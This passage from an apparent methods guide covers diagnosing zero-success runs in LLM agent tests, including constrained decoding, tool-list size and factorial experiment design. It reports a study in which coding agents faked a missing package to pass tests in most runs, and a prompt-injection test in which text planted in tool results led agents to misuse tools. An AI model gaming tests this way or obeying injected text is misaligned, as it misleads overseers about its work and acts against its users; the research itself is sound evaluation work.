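The comparison across models used one prompt, repeated five times per condition. By the earlier formula, a true tool-call rate of up to 45% is still plausible after five runs without a call. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which made no calls in more than 200 further queries. The trace doesn't establish the cause for models that mark their tool calls differently. GPT-5.4-mini, the one closed model in the comparison, kept calling tools with both settings on.

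The team in the invented example could create this fault while tidying its logs. Suppose it requires every message to the customer to be a JSON object with a "status" and a "message", but the server applies that schema to every reply. The agent could then say in valid JSON that it had issued the refund, but it couldn't call the refund tool. The result would be 0 in 6 however capable the model was.

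The team has to test the grammar directly, because replaying a reference solution involves no masking and so wouldn't reveal the fault. The test should feed the grammar each reference reply token by token and check that it allows every token. The replies should include ordinary messages to the customer and the reply that ends a run. A grammar that allows only tool calls would cause another zero-success result, because the agent could never finish and would act until it reached the turn limit.

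Li and colleagues' remedy is to generate in two passes. In the first, the agent uses its tools without a schema until it has what it needs. In the second, the harness switches the tools off, adds the collected results to the prompt and applies the schema to the final reply. Tool use rose from 0% to 100% of runs, and all final replies were valid JSON. Li and colleagues also report that end-to-end success rose from 0% to 100%, but they count a run as successful if the agent called a tool and returned valid JSON, whether or not the answer was correct.

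The second pass requires an extra model call and repeats much of the prompt. It also leaves the tool calls unconstrained, so it can't fix malformed ones. Fixing those would require a grammar that accepts either a correctly formatted tool call or a final reply in the required schema.

### The dispute over reasoning

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether format requirements make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with several ways of requiring JSON and other formats. The requirements usually lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter ones generally lowered it more. On classification tasks, the strictest setting often did as well as free text or better, perhaps because it limited the possible answers.

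One of their own findings suggests a cause other than the mask. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON replies always put the answer before the reasoning, so the model produced an answer before working through the problem. Tam and colleagues later tested GPT-4o-mini with a method that enforced a full schema. It scored lower than in free text on school mathematics (91.7% against 94.6%) but higher on the last-letter task (86.1% against 83.1%).

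In November 2024, Kurt disputed the paper's conclusion in *Say What You Mean*. He was writing for .txt, which sells structured-generation software and so had a commercial interest in the answer. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, a later review by someone outside both teams, agrees with .txt that the losses reported for Llama-3-8B-Instruct came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and misuse of a language model to extract the answers, but it doesn't conclude that structured output is harmless.

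Newer evidence suggests that most of the accuracy loss comes from asking for a format in the prompt. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it during generation lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of correctly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2% without raising accuracy.

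Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Three of the four closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. One of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, still lost 59 points on mathematics when the software enforced XML, because it filled the fields with placeholders instead of doing the calculation.

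The 2024 claim therefore still has some support for open-weight models, but it was too broad about the role of the constraint. *The Format Tax* excludes tool calling from its conclusions, and the losses on questions with no suitable tool show why the small decoder effect it found may not apply to tool calls. In the invented shop, the agent could write a short plan in free text before the grammar constrains the call. If the whole output has to be JSON, the reasoning field should come before the tool-name field.

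### A fair test

To test constrained decoding, the team should run the agent with and without the constraint, keeping the model, scenarios, prompt, tools, temperature and turn limit the same. Both arms need the same description of the format, because the description alone can change the results. Both should also use the repaired parser and the same retry rule. If the grammar also changes where a reply ends, the team needs a third arm that changes only the stopping point.

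The grammar should restrict the format of all calls. A rule that bans a specific call because it has already failed, as in the earlier experiment on repeated calls, is a different intervention and needs its own test.

The team can start with prompts saved from old runs, using little compute. From each saved prompt, it generates the next reply once with the constraint and once without. Comparing the replies shows the constraint's effect on individual calls, but only full runs can show whether the agent completes more requests.

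For each arm, the team should count replies with any tool call, malformed calls, well-formed calls to the wrong tool, calls to the right tool with wrong arguments, and successful runs. The first count shows whether an arm has no malformed calls only because the agent made no calls.

| Change when the constraint is on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Fewer malformed calls, more successes | Format errors were blocking requests that the agent could otherwise complete |
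| Fewer malformed calls, more wrong-tool calls, no more successes | The agent's mistakes are now readable, but it still chooses badly |
| No malformed calls and no tool calls at all | The constraint is blocking tool use |
| More successes, but also more actions when it should refuse | The constraint is pushing the agent towards using a tool |
| No change in malformed calls | The constraint may be inactive, or the calls may be running into the length limit |

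In the invented example, the parser rejected two calls, both valid. If the arm without constrained decoding produces no malformed calls after the team repairs the parser, constrained decoding has no format errors to prevent, and the team can leave it off.

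## Testing a smaller set of tools

In the invented example, the agent changed the billing address instead of the delivery address in one run and sent out the same size again in another. Both calls were well formed, so constrained decoding can't prevent these mistakes, but removing tools might. If the shop has a separate tool for each kind of address, an agent without the billing tool can't use it by mistake, although the team would then have made part of the agent's decision for it.

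### How a long list can hurt

Harnesses usually repeat the description of every tool in every turn, so a long list takes up prompt space throughout a run. The amount depends on the length of the descriptions as well as the number of tools. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 per tool. The agents in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) had 29 tools, whose descriptions took up little more than 2,000 tokens, or roughly 70 per tool.

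A tool list can cause a zero-success result just by being too long. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B ten tasks in simulated business systems and varied the number of available tools. The agent completed nine tasks with 42 tools, eight with 200 and none with 2,000. At 2,000, the prompt overflowed the model's context window, so the zero doesn't measure how well the model chooses tools.

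Longer lists are also more likely to contain similar tools, as *Chain-of-Tools* (2025) points out. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) used 370 functions from a public benchmark, including calc_area_triangle, calculate_triangle_area and calculate_area. A model could easily pick the wrong one even if these three were the only tools in the list.

### How a short list can mislead

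No set of four tools from the invented shop's 14 would cover all six scenarios, because cancelling an order, refunding an item and merging accounts need different tools. To test with only four, the team would have to choose a separate set for each scenario, and each set would reveal part of the solution. For example, if the refund tool is the only one left that changes records, the agent no longer has to work out that the customer needs a refund.

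The team might also remove a tool that the agent needs. For example, the reference refund was completed without listing the policy folder, so a tool set copied from it would lack the listing tool, which the agent may need to find the policy file. Naming that file in the prompt of every arm would solve this.

Sometimes the removed tool is the one the evaluation is about. If a customer asks for a refund that the shop's policy forbids, an agent without a refund tool passes even if its judgment is poor. In a small security test, Rai planted text in tool results to try to make the agent misuse its tools. The attack succeeded in 9.3% of 108 runs when the agent could search the full catalogue, and in none of 108 when a selector had cut the list to about 2.4 tools. Rai attributes the zero largely to the selector usually leaving out the tools the attacker wanted. The result is therefore weak evidence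 that the agent would have resisted the attack with those tools available.

### Separating four changes

Removing tools changes the number of tools, the length of the prompt, how similar the tools are to each other, and how much the list reveals about the answer. Each of these needs its own control.

| What changes | Control |
|---|---|
| Number of tools | Remove random tools that the scenario doesn't need, keep any that resemble the right one, and pad the prompt to its old length |
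| Prompt length | Offer the short list plus neutral text as long as the missing descriptions |
| Similarity between tools | Replace each near-duplicate with an unrelated tool whose description is equally long |
| Information about the answer | Keep every tool and name the needed ones in the prompt; report a hand-picked minimal set only as a ceiling |

The padding should have the same number of tokens as the missing tool descriptions, appear in the same place, and contain nothing useful for the task. The remaining tools should stay in the same order.

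When the team removes tools at random, it has to keep the ones that the scenario needs. If a scenario needs four of the 14, a random set of four would contain all of them only once in 1,001 draws. A list of just those four has no unneeded tools left to vary, so the team has to test an intermediate size, such as eight, to separate the effect of the number of tools from the effect of information. Even with eight, lucky guesses are more likely than with the full list. An agent that picks its next tool at random is right 7% of the time with 14 tools, 13% with eight and 25% with four.

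### A longer list under fixed limits

In *ToolBottleneckBench*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the tool list while holding the request, the facts and the correct answer fixed. They varied one of four factors at a time: the size of the catalogue that a retrieval program searches, the number of tools the model sees, the length of the workflow, and the format of the returned records. They tested 21 configurations, each a model with its provider and harness settings, on 36 groups of synthetic office tasks. They set the limits on tokens, calls and turns by the same rules throughout.

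Increasing the number of visible tools from 8 to 128 lowered success by 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 9.9 to 14.6). In those runs, the harness cut the list to the needed tools once the agent had called one of them, which requires knowing in advance which tools the task needs. When the full list stayed visible, the loss was 17.5 points. Longer workflows had no detectable average effect in the main experiment, and record format had only small effects.

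For every failed run, Xu and colleagues recorded the first requirement that the agent missed and the harness limit, if any, that ended the run. The first label alone would have been misleading, because it attributed 849 failures to tool selection even though the agent had made no call in any of them. In 838 of these runs, the model's reply had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. Nine configurations reported their reasoning tokens separately. In 120 of their 171 truncated first replies to the long list, the model had used the whole limit on reasoning before choosing a tool.

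Xu and colleagues then repeated the experiment for eight configurations with a reply limit of 16,384 tokens. In the six that had most often hit the old limit, the loss from the longer list shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. In an earlier test with a limit of 4,096 tokens, two of those six still hit the limit in at least a fifth of their runs with 128 tools, and their loss was almost as large as before. A team that tried only 4,096 tokens could have wrongly ruled out the reply limit as the cause.

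The reply limit doesn't explain every loss. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 18.1 points although it hit the limit in only 0.7% of its runs with the long list. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the number of tools, the length of their descriptions and their similarity, because the added tools were near-copies of the needed ones that differed in workspace, region or collection, and the descriptions grew from about 3,500 bytes to 55,000. The prompt told the agent how to recognise the right tools, which probably weakened the effect of similarity.

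The effect was less clear in ToolSandbox, an existing benchmark on which the team tested 12 configurations. Success was 2.9 points lower with every tool shown than with only the tools the benchmark assigns to each task, but the interval for the change ran from −7.0 to +0.5. Showing every tool also added about 17,000 tokens per run.

### Retrieving a short list

Many systems shorten the list automatically, using a retrieval program that compares the request with the tool descriptions and shows the model only the best matches. Repantis and colleagues tested this with 120 questions and the 370 functions, using keyword search to rank the functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to choose exactly one from the top of the ranking. The researchers varied only the length of the list, keeping the descriptions and their order the same. In one condition, a small learned program decided how many functions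 to show for each question.

| Functions shown | Right one on the list | Right choice when it was on the list | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Each row in the middle column of percentages covers a different set of questions, so the column doesn't show that short lists are better. The longer list included the right function for more of the hard questions, which lowered its average. On the 78 questions where keyword search ranked the right function first, the adaptive list led to 75 correct choices and the list of five to 74. On the 23 where it ranked second to fifth, the adaptive list led to 11 correct choices and the list of five to 14. Alternatives did lead to wrong choices, since the list of five contained the right function for all 23 of those questions and the model chose it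 only 14 times. But the adaptive list lost three correct choices by leaving out the right function and gained only one by removing alternatives.

A retrieval program can also look better than it is, because a list of K tools drawn at random from N contains a particular tool with probability K/N. Repantis and colleagues correct for this with

log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

where P_obs is how often the list contains the right tool and P_rand is how often a random list of the same length would. Each doubling over chance adds 1. With five of 370 functions, P_rand is 1.4%, and the observed 84.2% scores about 6. With four of the invented shop's 14 tools, P_rand is 29%, so even a perfect retrieval program would score only 1.8.

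In a large catalogue, poor retrieval can cause a near-zero result by itself. Xu and colleagues had two programs pick 16 tools from 2,048. Keyword matching included all the required tools in 19.4% of its lists, while a program that first chose the right connected service did so in 77.8%. No model could have completed a task without the required tools, so they counted every run with a missing tool as a failure of the whole system. If the team in the invented example uses retrieval, it should count such runs the same way and report how often the required tools were missing.

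Retrieval works better when the request identifies the tools clearly. In a small pilot on tasks that Xu and colleagues had already inspected, each request stated which workspace, region and collection to use, which is more detail than a shop's customers usually give. A program that matched these words to the tool descriptions turned 40 of 65 failed runs into successes, compared with 16 for retrying alone and 64 for switching to a stronger model.

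### Hand-picked sets as a ceiling

The largest gains come from tool lists built with knowledge of the solution. *ToolMenuBench* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested seven models on simulated office tasks with 25, 100 and 250 tools. The models succeeded in 32.1% of runs when they saw every tool, and in 22.1% when they saw about five tools chosen by keyword. A third method used a record of what each tool requires and changes to show only tools that would bring the task closer to its goal at that moment. It showed one tool on average, and the models succeeded in 85.7% of runs.

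The keyword result is good evidence that a short list doesn't help by itself. The 85.7% figure, however, measures how well models follow a plan, because the method had already worked out the next step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed only 62.2% of the tasks this way, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same family, completed all of them. A crowded list can't explain failures when only one tool was available, so someone should read those transcripts.

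Rai more cautiously reports an arm of this kind, in which the agent received exactly the tools that a reference program had used to solve the task. Rai says that this list "leaks the task plan" and treats the result as a ceiling. The study tested three open-weight agents on 119 tasks with a catalogue of 42 tools. In two other arms, a small model selected 2.6 tools on average and missed a needed tool in three of the 119 tasks.

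| Agent | All tools, JSON calls | Selected tools, JSON calls | Selected tools, scripts | Reference tools, scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 82.4% | 98.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 86.6% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 56.3% | 67.2% | 68.1% |

The two columns with JSON calls compare a long list with a short one, and the two with scripts compare a realistic selection with the ceiling set by the reference tools. Comparing the first column with the last would mix the effect of changing the tool list with the effect of letting the agent write scripts. The ceiling is most informative for Nemotron, which still failed almost a third of the tasks with the reference tools. It did hardly better with them than with the selected tools, so improving the selection further would barely help. The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates, and each agent attempted each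 task once per arm, so differences of a few points are unreliable.

### Small and frontier models

Weaker models may gain more from a short tool list. In Rai's experiment, selecting tools raised Nemotron's success by 20 points and barely changed that of the two stronger agents. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol lost nothing when the list grew from 8 tools to 128, while Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 52 points. But GPT-6 Luna, which is cheaper than Opus and Sol, also lost nothing in the main runs, and GLM-5.3 lost 54 points, more than the 29 lost by its smaller and much cheaper Flash version. Losses were more closely related to how often a configuration hit the reply limit than to model size.

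In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a frontier model redesign the harness for three small models on seven business tasks. On one task, finding anomalies in sensor data, Gemma-4-26B completed 5.0% of test cases with the original harness and 99.4% with the new one, which offered seven tools instead of more than 40. However, the new harness also included a purpose-built query tool and an explanation of how the database tables were named, and the researchers did not test the shorter tool list alone. Of all the redesigned harnesses, 86% added information or instructions to the prompt, while only 29% filtered or adjusted the tools.

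Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, scored 98.9% on the same task in the original harness, so a strong model can do the task despite the long list. Yang and colleagues never ran Gemini in a redesigned harness, so their results can't show whether small models benefit more than strong ones from a redesign. The smallest model, Ministral-3-8B, scored 0% on this task both before and after the search for a better harness.

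### From 14 tools to 4

The address correction is a good scenario for testing this fix, because the agent failed it by choosing the wrong tool. Suppose the task needs four tools: find the customer, open the order, track the parcel and change the delivery address. The other ten include the one that changes the billing address.

Repantis and colleagues use an estimate of about 200 tokens per tool description. At that rate, the full list takes 2,800 tokens per turn and the short one takes 800. Saving 2,000 tokens is unlikely to matter much unless the context window is very small. Confusion between the two address tools is a more plausible cause.

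The team should first compare all 14 tools with the minimal four, keeping everything else the same. The minimal set shortens the prompt, removes the similar tool and reveals most of the answer, so it gives the fix its best chance. If it brings no improvement over enough runs, the team can stop there. If it does, four more arms can show why:

- the minimal four with 2,000 tokens of neutral text;
- eight tools, namely the minimal four, the billing tool and three others drawn at random for each run, padded to the full length;
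- 14 tools, with an unrelated one in place of the billing tool;
- all 14 tools, with a sentence in the prompt that names the four needed.

| Outcome | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails with 14 tools and with the minimal four | A shorter list isn't enough to make this agent succeed | That the model can't correct an address, since another fault may remain |
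| The minimal four help, but not with padding | The shorter prompt accounts for the gain, perhaps because of a token limit | That the agent confuses its tools |
| Replacing the billing tool helps as much as the minimal four | The agent confuses the two address tools | That fewer tools would help in other scenarios |
| Eight tools help although the billing tool is still there | The number of alternatives matters | That four would be better than eight |
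| Only the minimal four and the sentence naming them help | The agent can make the correction once someone has picked out the tools | That it can pick them itself, or that a retrieval program could |
| The agent does worse with the minimal four | The team may have removed a tool that the agent's approach needed | That short lists harm agents in general |

For the last outcome, the team can use the logs to settle the question if they record calls to tools that weren't available. In every arm, the team should also log why each reply ended, so that it doesn't mistake a reply cut off by the token limit for a bad choice.

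Even if removing the billing tool fixes the address correction, the shop can't launch the agent without that tool, because some customers will need to change a billing address. The team could instead rename the two tools, describe the difference between them more clearly, or merge them into one tool that requires the agent to specify the type of address. The team would then have to test that version with all the shop's other tools available.

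## Comparing the fixes in one experiment

The team in the invented example has three fixes to compare: a different turn rule, constrained decoding and a smaller tool set. If it tried each one separately on the six scenarios and kept whichever scored best, it could detect only very large improvements, because each fix would get only six single runs. A fix that works only together with another would also look useless when tested alone.

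### What six single runs can show

Suppose one fix raises the result from 0 in 6 to 4 in 6. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be by chance. If the fix did nothing, the four successes were equally likely to fall on any four of the 12 runs. There are 495 ways to choose four runs out of 12, and in 15 of them (3.0%) all four runs had the fix. Counting the equally extreme result in the opposite direction gives a two-sided p-value of 6.1%, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so the team can't rule out chance.

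Fisher's test treats the 12 runs as unrelated, although both arms use the same six scenarios. The sign test compares each scenario's results in the two arms and counts only the scenarios whose result changed. If the fix did nothing, each change would be equally likely to be an improvement or a regression, so if all c changes are improvements, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5^c.

| Successes with the fix, against 0 in 6 without it | Fisher's test | Sign test |
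|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18% | 25% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Fisher's test therefore requires at least five successes, and the sign test requires all six scenarios to change. A fix that raised the true success rate to 30% would produce five or more successes only 1% of the time, and one that raised it to 80% would do so only 66% of the time. A single genuine success would refute the claim that the agent can't do the task, but it wouldn't show that the fix caused it.

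To plan a larger comparison, the team can use the normal approximation for the number of runs per arm:

n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the fix, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Detecting a rise from 5% to 30% takes 36 runs per arm, or about 43 with Fisher's stricter test. Detecting a rise from 5% to 15% takes about 140 per arm.

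*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* shows that small comparisons can mislead. Before its work on small agents, the project tested a larger, 31-billion-parameter model, running each task once per configuration. A design in which one agent passed the task to another solved 20 of 30 tasks. The standard agent solved 17, all of which the two-agent design also solved, so the p-value for the difference is 0.25. On 40 further tasks, a revised version of the design solved 19 and the standard agent solved 20. Hardware also affected results: an agent run from identical files solved six of ten tasks on one set of hardware and three on another.

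Ten runs per arm are not much better. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a small model that wrote its closing message twice in different words. In ten real runs per option, telling the model in the prompt not to repeat itself did not lower the rate, and neither did adding a reworded tool result to that instruction. A rule about what the harness displays removed the duplicate. Joshi recommends counting such habits in ten runs before and after any change of wording. But if a habit appeared in all ten runs before the change, it would have to be absent from at least five of the ten runs afterwards for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 5%. Joshi's result is therefore evidence against a large effect of the wording, but the test could have missed a moderate one. The display rule needs less statistical evidence because it doesn't depend on the model changing its behaviour.

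### Why testing one fix at a time can fail

Suppose three faults remain in the invented shop. The turn limit cuts runs off, malformed calls ruin them, and the long tool list leads the agent to choose the wrong tool. Each fault independently makes 90% of runs fail, and each fix completely removes one fault. Without any faults, the agent would succeed in 80% of runs.

| Faults repaired | Calculation | Success rate |
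|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.08% |
| One | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.8% |
| Two | 0.8 × 0.1 | 8% |
| Three | 0.8 | 80% |

If the team tried each fix alone on six scenarios, there would be an 87% chance that all 18 runs would fail. The team would then probably discard three fixes that together would have solved the problem. Larger samples would help, but detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.08% to 0.8% takes about 1,300 runs per arm. With all three fixes on, six runs would almost certainly include a success.

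A similar pattern has occurred in real agents. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested agents that prepare software so that its tests can run. In two test cases, the software needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get, so whenever the agent passed the tests, it had cheated, usually by faking the package. Matter tried a written policy against cheating, a tool for reporting problems, and an extra rule in the policy that explicitly banned replacement packages. The table shows how many times the agent cheated in 16 runs.

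| Policy | Reporting tool | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 16 | 16 |
| None | Yes | 16 | 16 |
| General | No | 16 | 16 |
| General | Yes | 5 | 16 |
| With the explicit rule | No | 3 | 14 |
| With the explicit rule | Yes | 0 | 2 |

For Luna, the general policy and the reporting tool each had no effect alone, but together they prevented cheating in 11 of 16 runs. The combined version also told the agent to report conflicts with the policy, which may explain part of the gain. Qwen cheated in every run with the same combination. When the policy included the explicit rule, adding the reporting tool reduced Qwen's cheating from 14 runs to 2. Testing each measure alone would have missed most of these effects. Results from only one of the models would also have poorly predicted the other's.

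Changing everything at once has the opposite problem, because it doesn't show which change worked. In Repo2Run, an existing harness for preparing software, Matter tried a different set of measures: a ban on replacement packages in the prompt itself, the reporting tool, and a rule that ended the run once the agent had reported a problem. Matter also converted every action to a built-in tool call, but Qwen3.5-Plus still cheated in 13 of 16 runs. Cheating fell to 0 of 16 after Matter then replaced the harness's prompt and removed a reminder to pass the tests that had appeared after every step. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but as Matter acknowledges, the data can't show whether the new prompt, the missing reminder or both caused it. Two more arms, each with only one of these changes, would have helped to separate their effects.

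Many published comparisons have the same weakness. Baltes and Treude (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, used language models to classify 325 coding-agent experiments from 146 papers. Of the 226 experiments that compared harnesses or their settings, 35 never changed the harness alone. In 115, at least one comparison changed the model and the harness together.

### Testing all eight combinations

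Each of the three fixes can be on or off, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The team in the invented example writes three more scenarios, making nine, and runs each once in every combination, for a total of 72 runs. The table shows the expected results if the three faults work as described above.

| Turn rule | Constrained decoding | Fewer tools | Success rate | Expected successes in nine runs |
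|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Off | 0.08% | 0.01 |
| On | Off | Off | 0.8% | 0.07 |
| Off | On | Off | 0.8% | 0.07 |
| Off | Off | On | 0.8% | 0.07 |
| On | On | Off | 8% | 0.7 |
| On | Off | On | 8% | 0.7 |
| Off | On | On | 8% | 0.7 |
| On | On | On | 80% | 7.2 |

To judge the turn rule, the team compares the four combinations that include it with the four that don't, with 36 runs on each side. The average success rate is (0.8 + 8 + 8 + 80)/4, or 24%, with the rule on and (0.08 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 8)/4, or 2.4%, with it off. The same 72 runs can be split the same way to judge each of the other two fixes, because every run has each fix either on or off. Testing each fix separately against a shared baseline, with 36 runs per arm, would take 144 runs and would probably not detect any improvement.

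A typical result for each fix would be nine successes against one, with a p-value of 1.4% by Fisher's test. Since the team is testing three fixes, it should correct for the added chance of a false alarm. Under Holm's method, the smallest of the three p-values must be below 5%/3, or 1.7%, so this result would just pass.

The design can also identify a fix that does nothing. Suppose the only faults were malformed calls and the long tool list, and the turn rule was useless. The average success rate would then be 24% with or without the turn rule, while the other two fixes would still show a large difference. A team that had only tested all three fixes together would have kept the useless rule.

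The averages can mislead, because no combination has a success rate of 24%. In the example with three faults, the turn rule adds less than one percentage point by itself and 72 points when the other two fixes are on. About three quarters of all expected successes come from the combination with all three fixes, so the three comparisons rely mostly on the same seven or so runs and are not independent confirmations. The team should publish the results of all eight combinations along with the averages. It can't learn much about any one combination from nine runs, because 0 successes in 9 is compatible with a success rate of up to 28%.

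### Cheaper designs

Running only some of the combinations saves money but relies on assumptions about how the fixes interact. Baltes and Treude plan to test five harness extensions in 16 of the 32 possible combinations, assuming that interactions among three or more extensions are negligible. That may be reasonable for extensions to a harness that already works, but it is a bad assumption after a zero-success result, when several faults may each be blocking most runs.

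In the invented example, the team might try to save half the runs by testing each fix alone and then all three together. Suppose again that the turn rule is useless and the other two fixes repair the only two faults. The two combinations that include the turn rule have success rates of 0.8% and 80%, an average of about 40%. The other two each have a success rate of 8%, so the useless rule would appear to multiply the success rate by about five.

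Another design has one arm with all three fixes and three arms that each leave out one fix. With nine scenarios, it needs only 36 runs. In the example with three faults, removing any one fix would lower the success rate from 80% to 8%, a drop that nine runs per arm could often detect. This design is a good choice when the team mainly wants to know which fixes it can leave out.

*Harness^2* (2026) used this approach on an improved harness, which scored 80.8 on average, compared with 72.4 for the original. Removing the prompt components lowered its score by 1.5 points, removing the scripts by 3.7, and removing the skills by 5.3. These losses add up to 10.5 points, more than the 8.4-point gain, so the components may partly depend on each other. Noise could also explain the difference.

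Removing one fix at a time fails when two fixes repair the same fault. For instance, if the shop's lenient parser could read malformed calls, switching off either that parser or constrained decoding would change nothing, and the team might wrongly conclude that it needs neither. The team would need an arm with both switched off to see the drop in performance.

### Runs from the same scenario

The 36 runs on each side of a comparison come from only nine scenarios. Both sides use the same nine, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. But repeating a refund scenario won't show whether a fix helps with anything other than refunds.

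A sign-flip test takes this into account. For each scenario, the team counts the successes in the four combinations with the fix and subtracts those in the four without it. If the fix did nothing, each of the nine differences would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The team calculates the total for all 512 possible patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of these totals that are at least as far from zero as the observed total. In the example with three faults, about seven scenarios would favour each fix. Six in favour and none against are enough for a p-value of about 3%.

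Scenarios can also be related. If three of the nine are versions of the same refund, they are closer to one independent test than to three. Matter's groups of 16 runs came from two test cases, eight runs each, so they are good evidence about those cases but much weaker evidence about other missing packages.

With one run per scenario in each combination, the team can't tell whether a fix failed on a particular scenario because it doesn't suit that scenario or because of bad luck. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in scores into parts for the model, the harness, their interaction, and repeated runs. Measuring the last part requires repeats. But if the team can do 144 runs, it will usually learn more from adding nine scenarios than from running the same nine twice.

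### The order of work

The team in the invented example can avoid paying for most of these runs until it has reason to expect a useful result.

1. Repair every known fault in the parser, mock environment and scorer, and repeat the control runs.
2. Run all nine scenarios again without any of the three fixes.
3. Run them with all three fixes on.
4. If that helps, run all eight combinations.
5. Confirm the chosen combination on new scenarios under a rule written beforehand.

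The repairs come first because a fault that blocks every run would produce 0 successes in 72 runs, whatever the fixes did. The repairs may also make the experiment unnecessary, since the team may not need any of the fixes if the agent succeeds often enough in the second step.

If the third step produces no successes, a blocking fault may remain or the agent may be unable to do the tasks. One fix may also be cancelling out the others. Baltes and Treude cite a study that tested four kinds of harness change separately and together. On hard tasks, the agent solved more with only the memory changes than with all four kinds combined. The team should read the logs and check that the agent is still making tool calls, since a badly applied output format can prevent them. It can then test the three combinations that each leave out one fix.

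If the third step succeeds, the team could keep all three fixes, but each has a drawback. Longer runs are more expensive, constrained decoding can make an agent act when it should decline, and a shorter tool list limits which requests the shop can handle. A good result for the whole set also doesn't show that every fix is needed. *Asclepius* (2026) added three components to a clinical agent, and all three together did better than any single one on two measures. But adding one of them, an automatically revised operating manual, to the other two raised the overall score by only 0.12 points (p = 0.36).

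In the fourth step, the team should rerun all eight combinations, including the two already tried. It continues past the third step only if those runs went well, so reusing them would favour the combination with all three fixes. It should also mix the order of the runs so that a slow server or an outage doesn't affect only one combination. *Contain, Conform, Compare* could not separate the effect of configuration from that of session in its larger-model experiments, because some configurations ran in separate sessions under different loads.

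The harness version has to stay the same too. Baltes and Treude describe a comparison of 35 releases of one coding harness with the same model, in which tokens per task rose from about 391,000 to nearly 668,000 without any gain in tasks solved. An automatic update halfway through the experiment could make one arm appear to need more tokens than another, or cause later runs to hit a token limit that earlier runs never reached.

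Scenarios in which the agent should refuse need a separate analysis, because an agent that does nothing may pass them.

### Why the best arm needs another test

The top score among several arms is usually partly due to luck. Suppose all eight combinations in the invented example had a true success rate of 20%. With nine runs each, the highest of the eight scores would average about 40%. Reporting that score would make the success rate look about twice as high as it is.

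*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* records three attempts to improve a small coding agent, each with a screening test and a confirmation test. In the screening test, several variants and the unchanged agent each ran twice on the same 48 tasks. The confirmation test compared the variant with the most successes to the unchanged agent on tasks not used in screening, with four runs per task.

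| What the variants changed | Variants screened | Lead of the best in screening | Gain on new tasks | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly the prompt | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points | 60% |
| How the agent edits files | 2 | +1.0 | −0.39 | 60% |
| An added step with a second agent | 2 | +5.2 | +4.10 | 4% |

None of the three variants passed the rule the project had set beforehand. The rule required a gain of at least 3.45 points, a one-sided p-value of 2.5% or less, and gains that did not depend on a single software project. It also limited the extra running time. The third variant failed only the p-value condition.

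Chance could explain much of the leads in screening. An arm's screening score had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points between sessions. If none of the variants differed from the original agent, the best of five would still lead it by 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2. Under that assumption, the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed was 9% in the first screening, 59% in the second and 10% in the third. All five variants beat the original agent in the first screening, but the original had its lowest score of the three screenings there, which increased every variant's lead.

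The project also ran the unchanged agent twice on the same 128 tasks, four times per task in each session. It succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other, a difference of 1.17 points. The totals were close because most tasks had the same outcome every time. The agent never solved the 83 tasks mentioned in the first section and always solved 10 others, so only the remaining 35 could make the totals differ. The second and third variants together solved 7 of the 83 unsolved tasks at least once, with 10 successes in 664 runs. An unchanged agent that rarely solves a task could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the variants made new tasks solvable. For the same reason, a team's first success after a zero may not be due to its latest change.

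The third variant succeeded in 118 runs, against 97 for the original agent in the same session. That difference is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from repeating the same tasks, so the two agents probably do differ on those tasks. The rule tested whether the gain would extend to other software projects, and the evidence for that was weaker because most of the net gain came from three projects with 27 of the 128 tasks. A gain that was "not confirmed" may still be real, since it was estimated beforehand that a test of this size would detect a real gain of the required size only about half the time.
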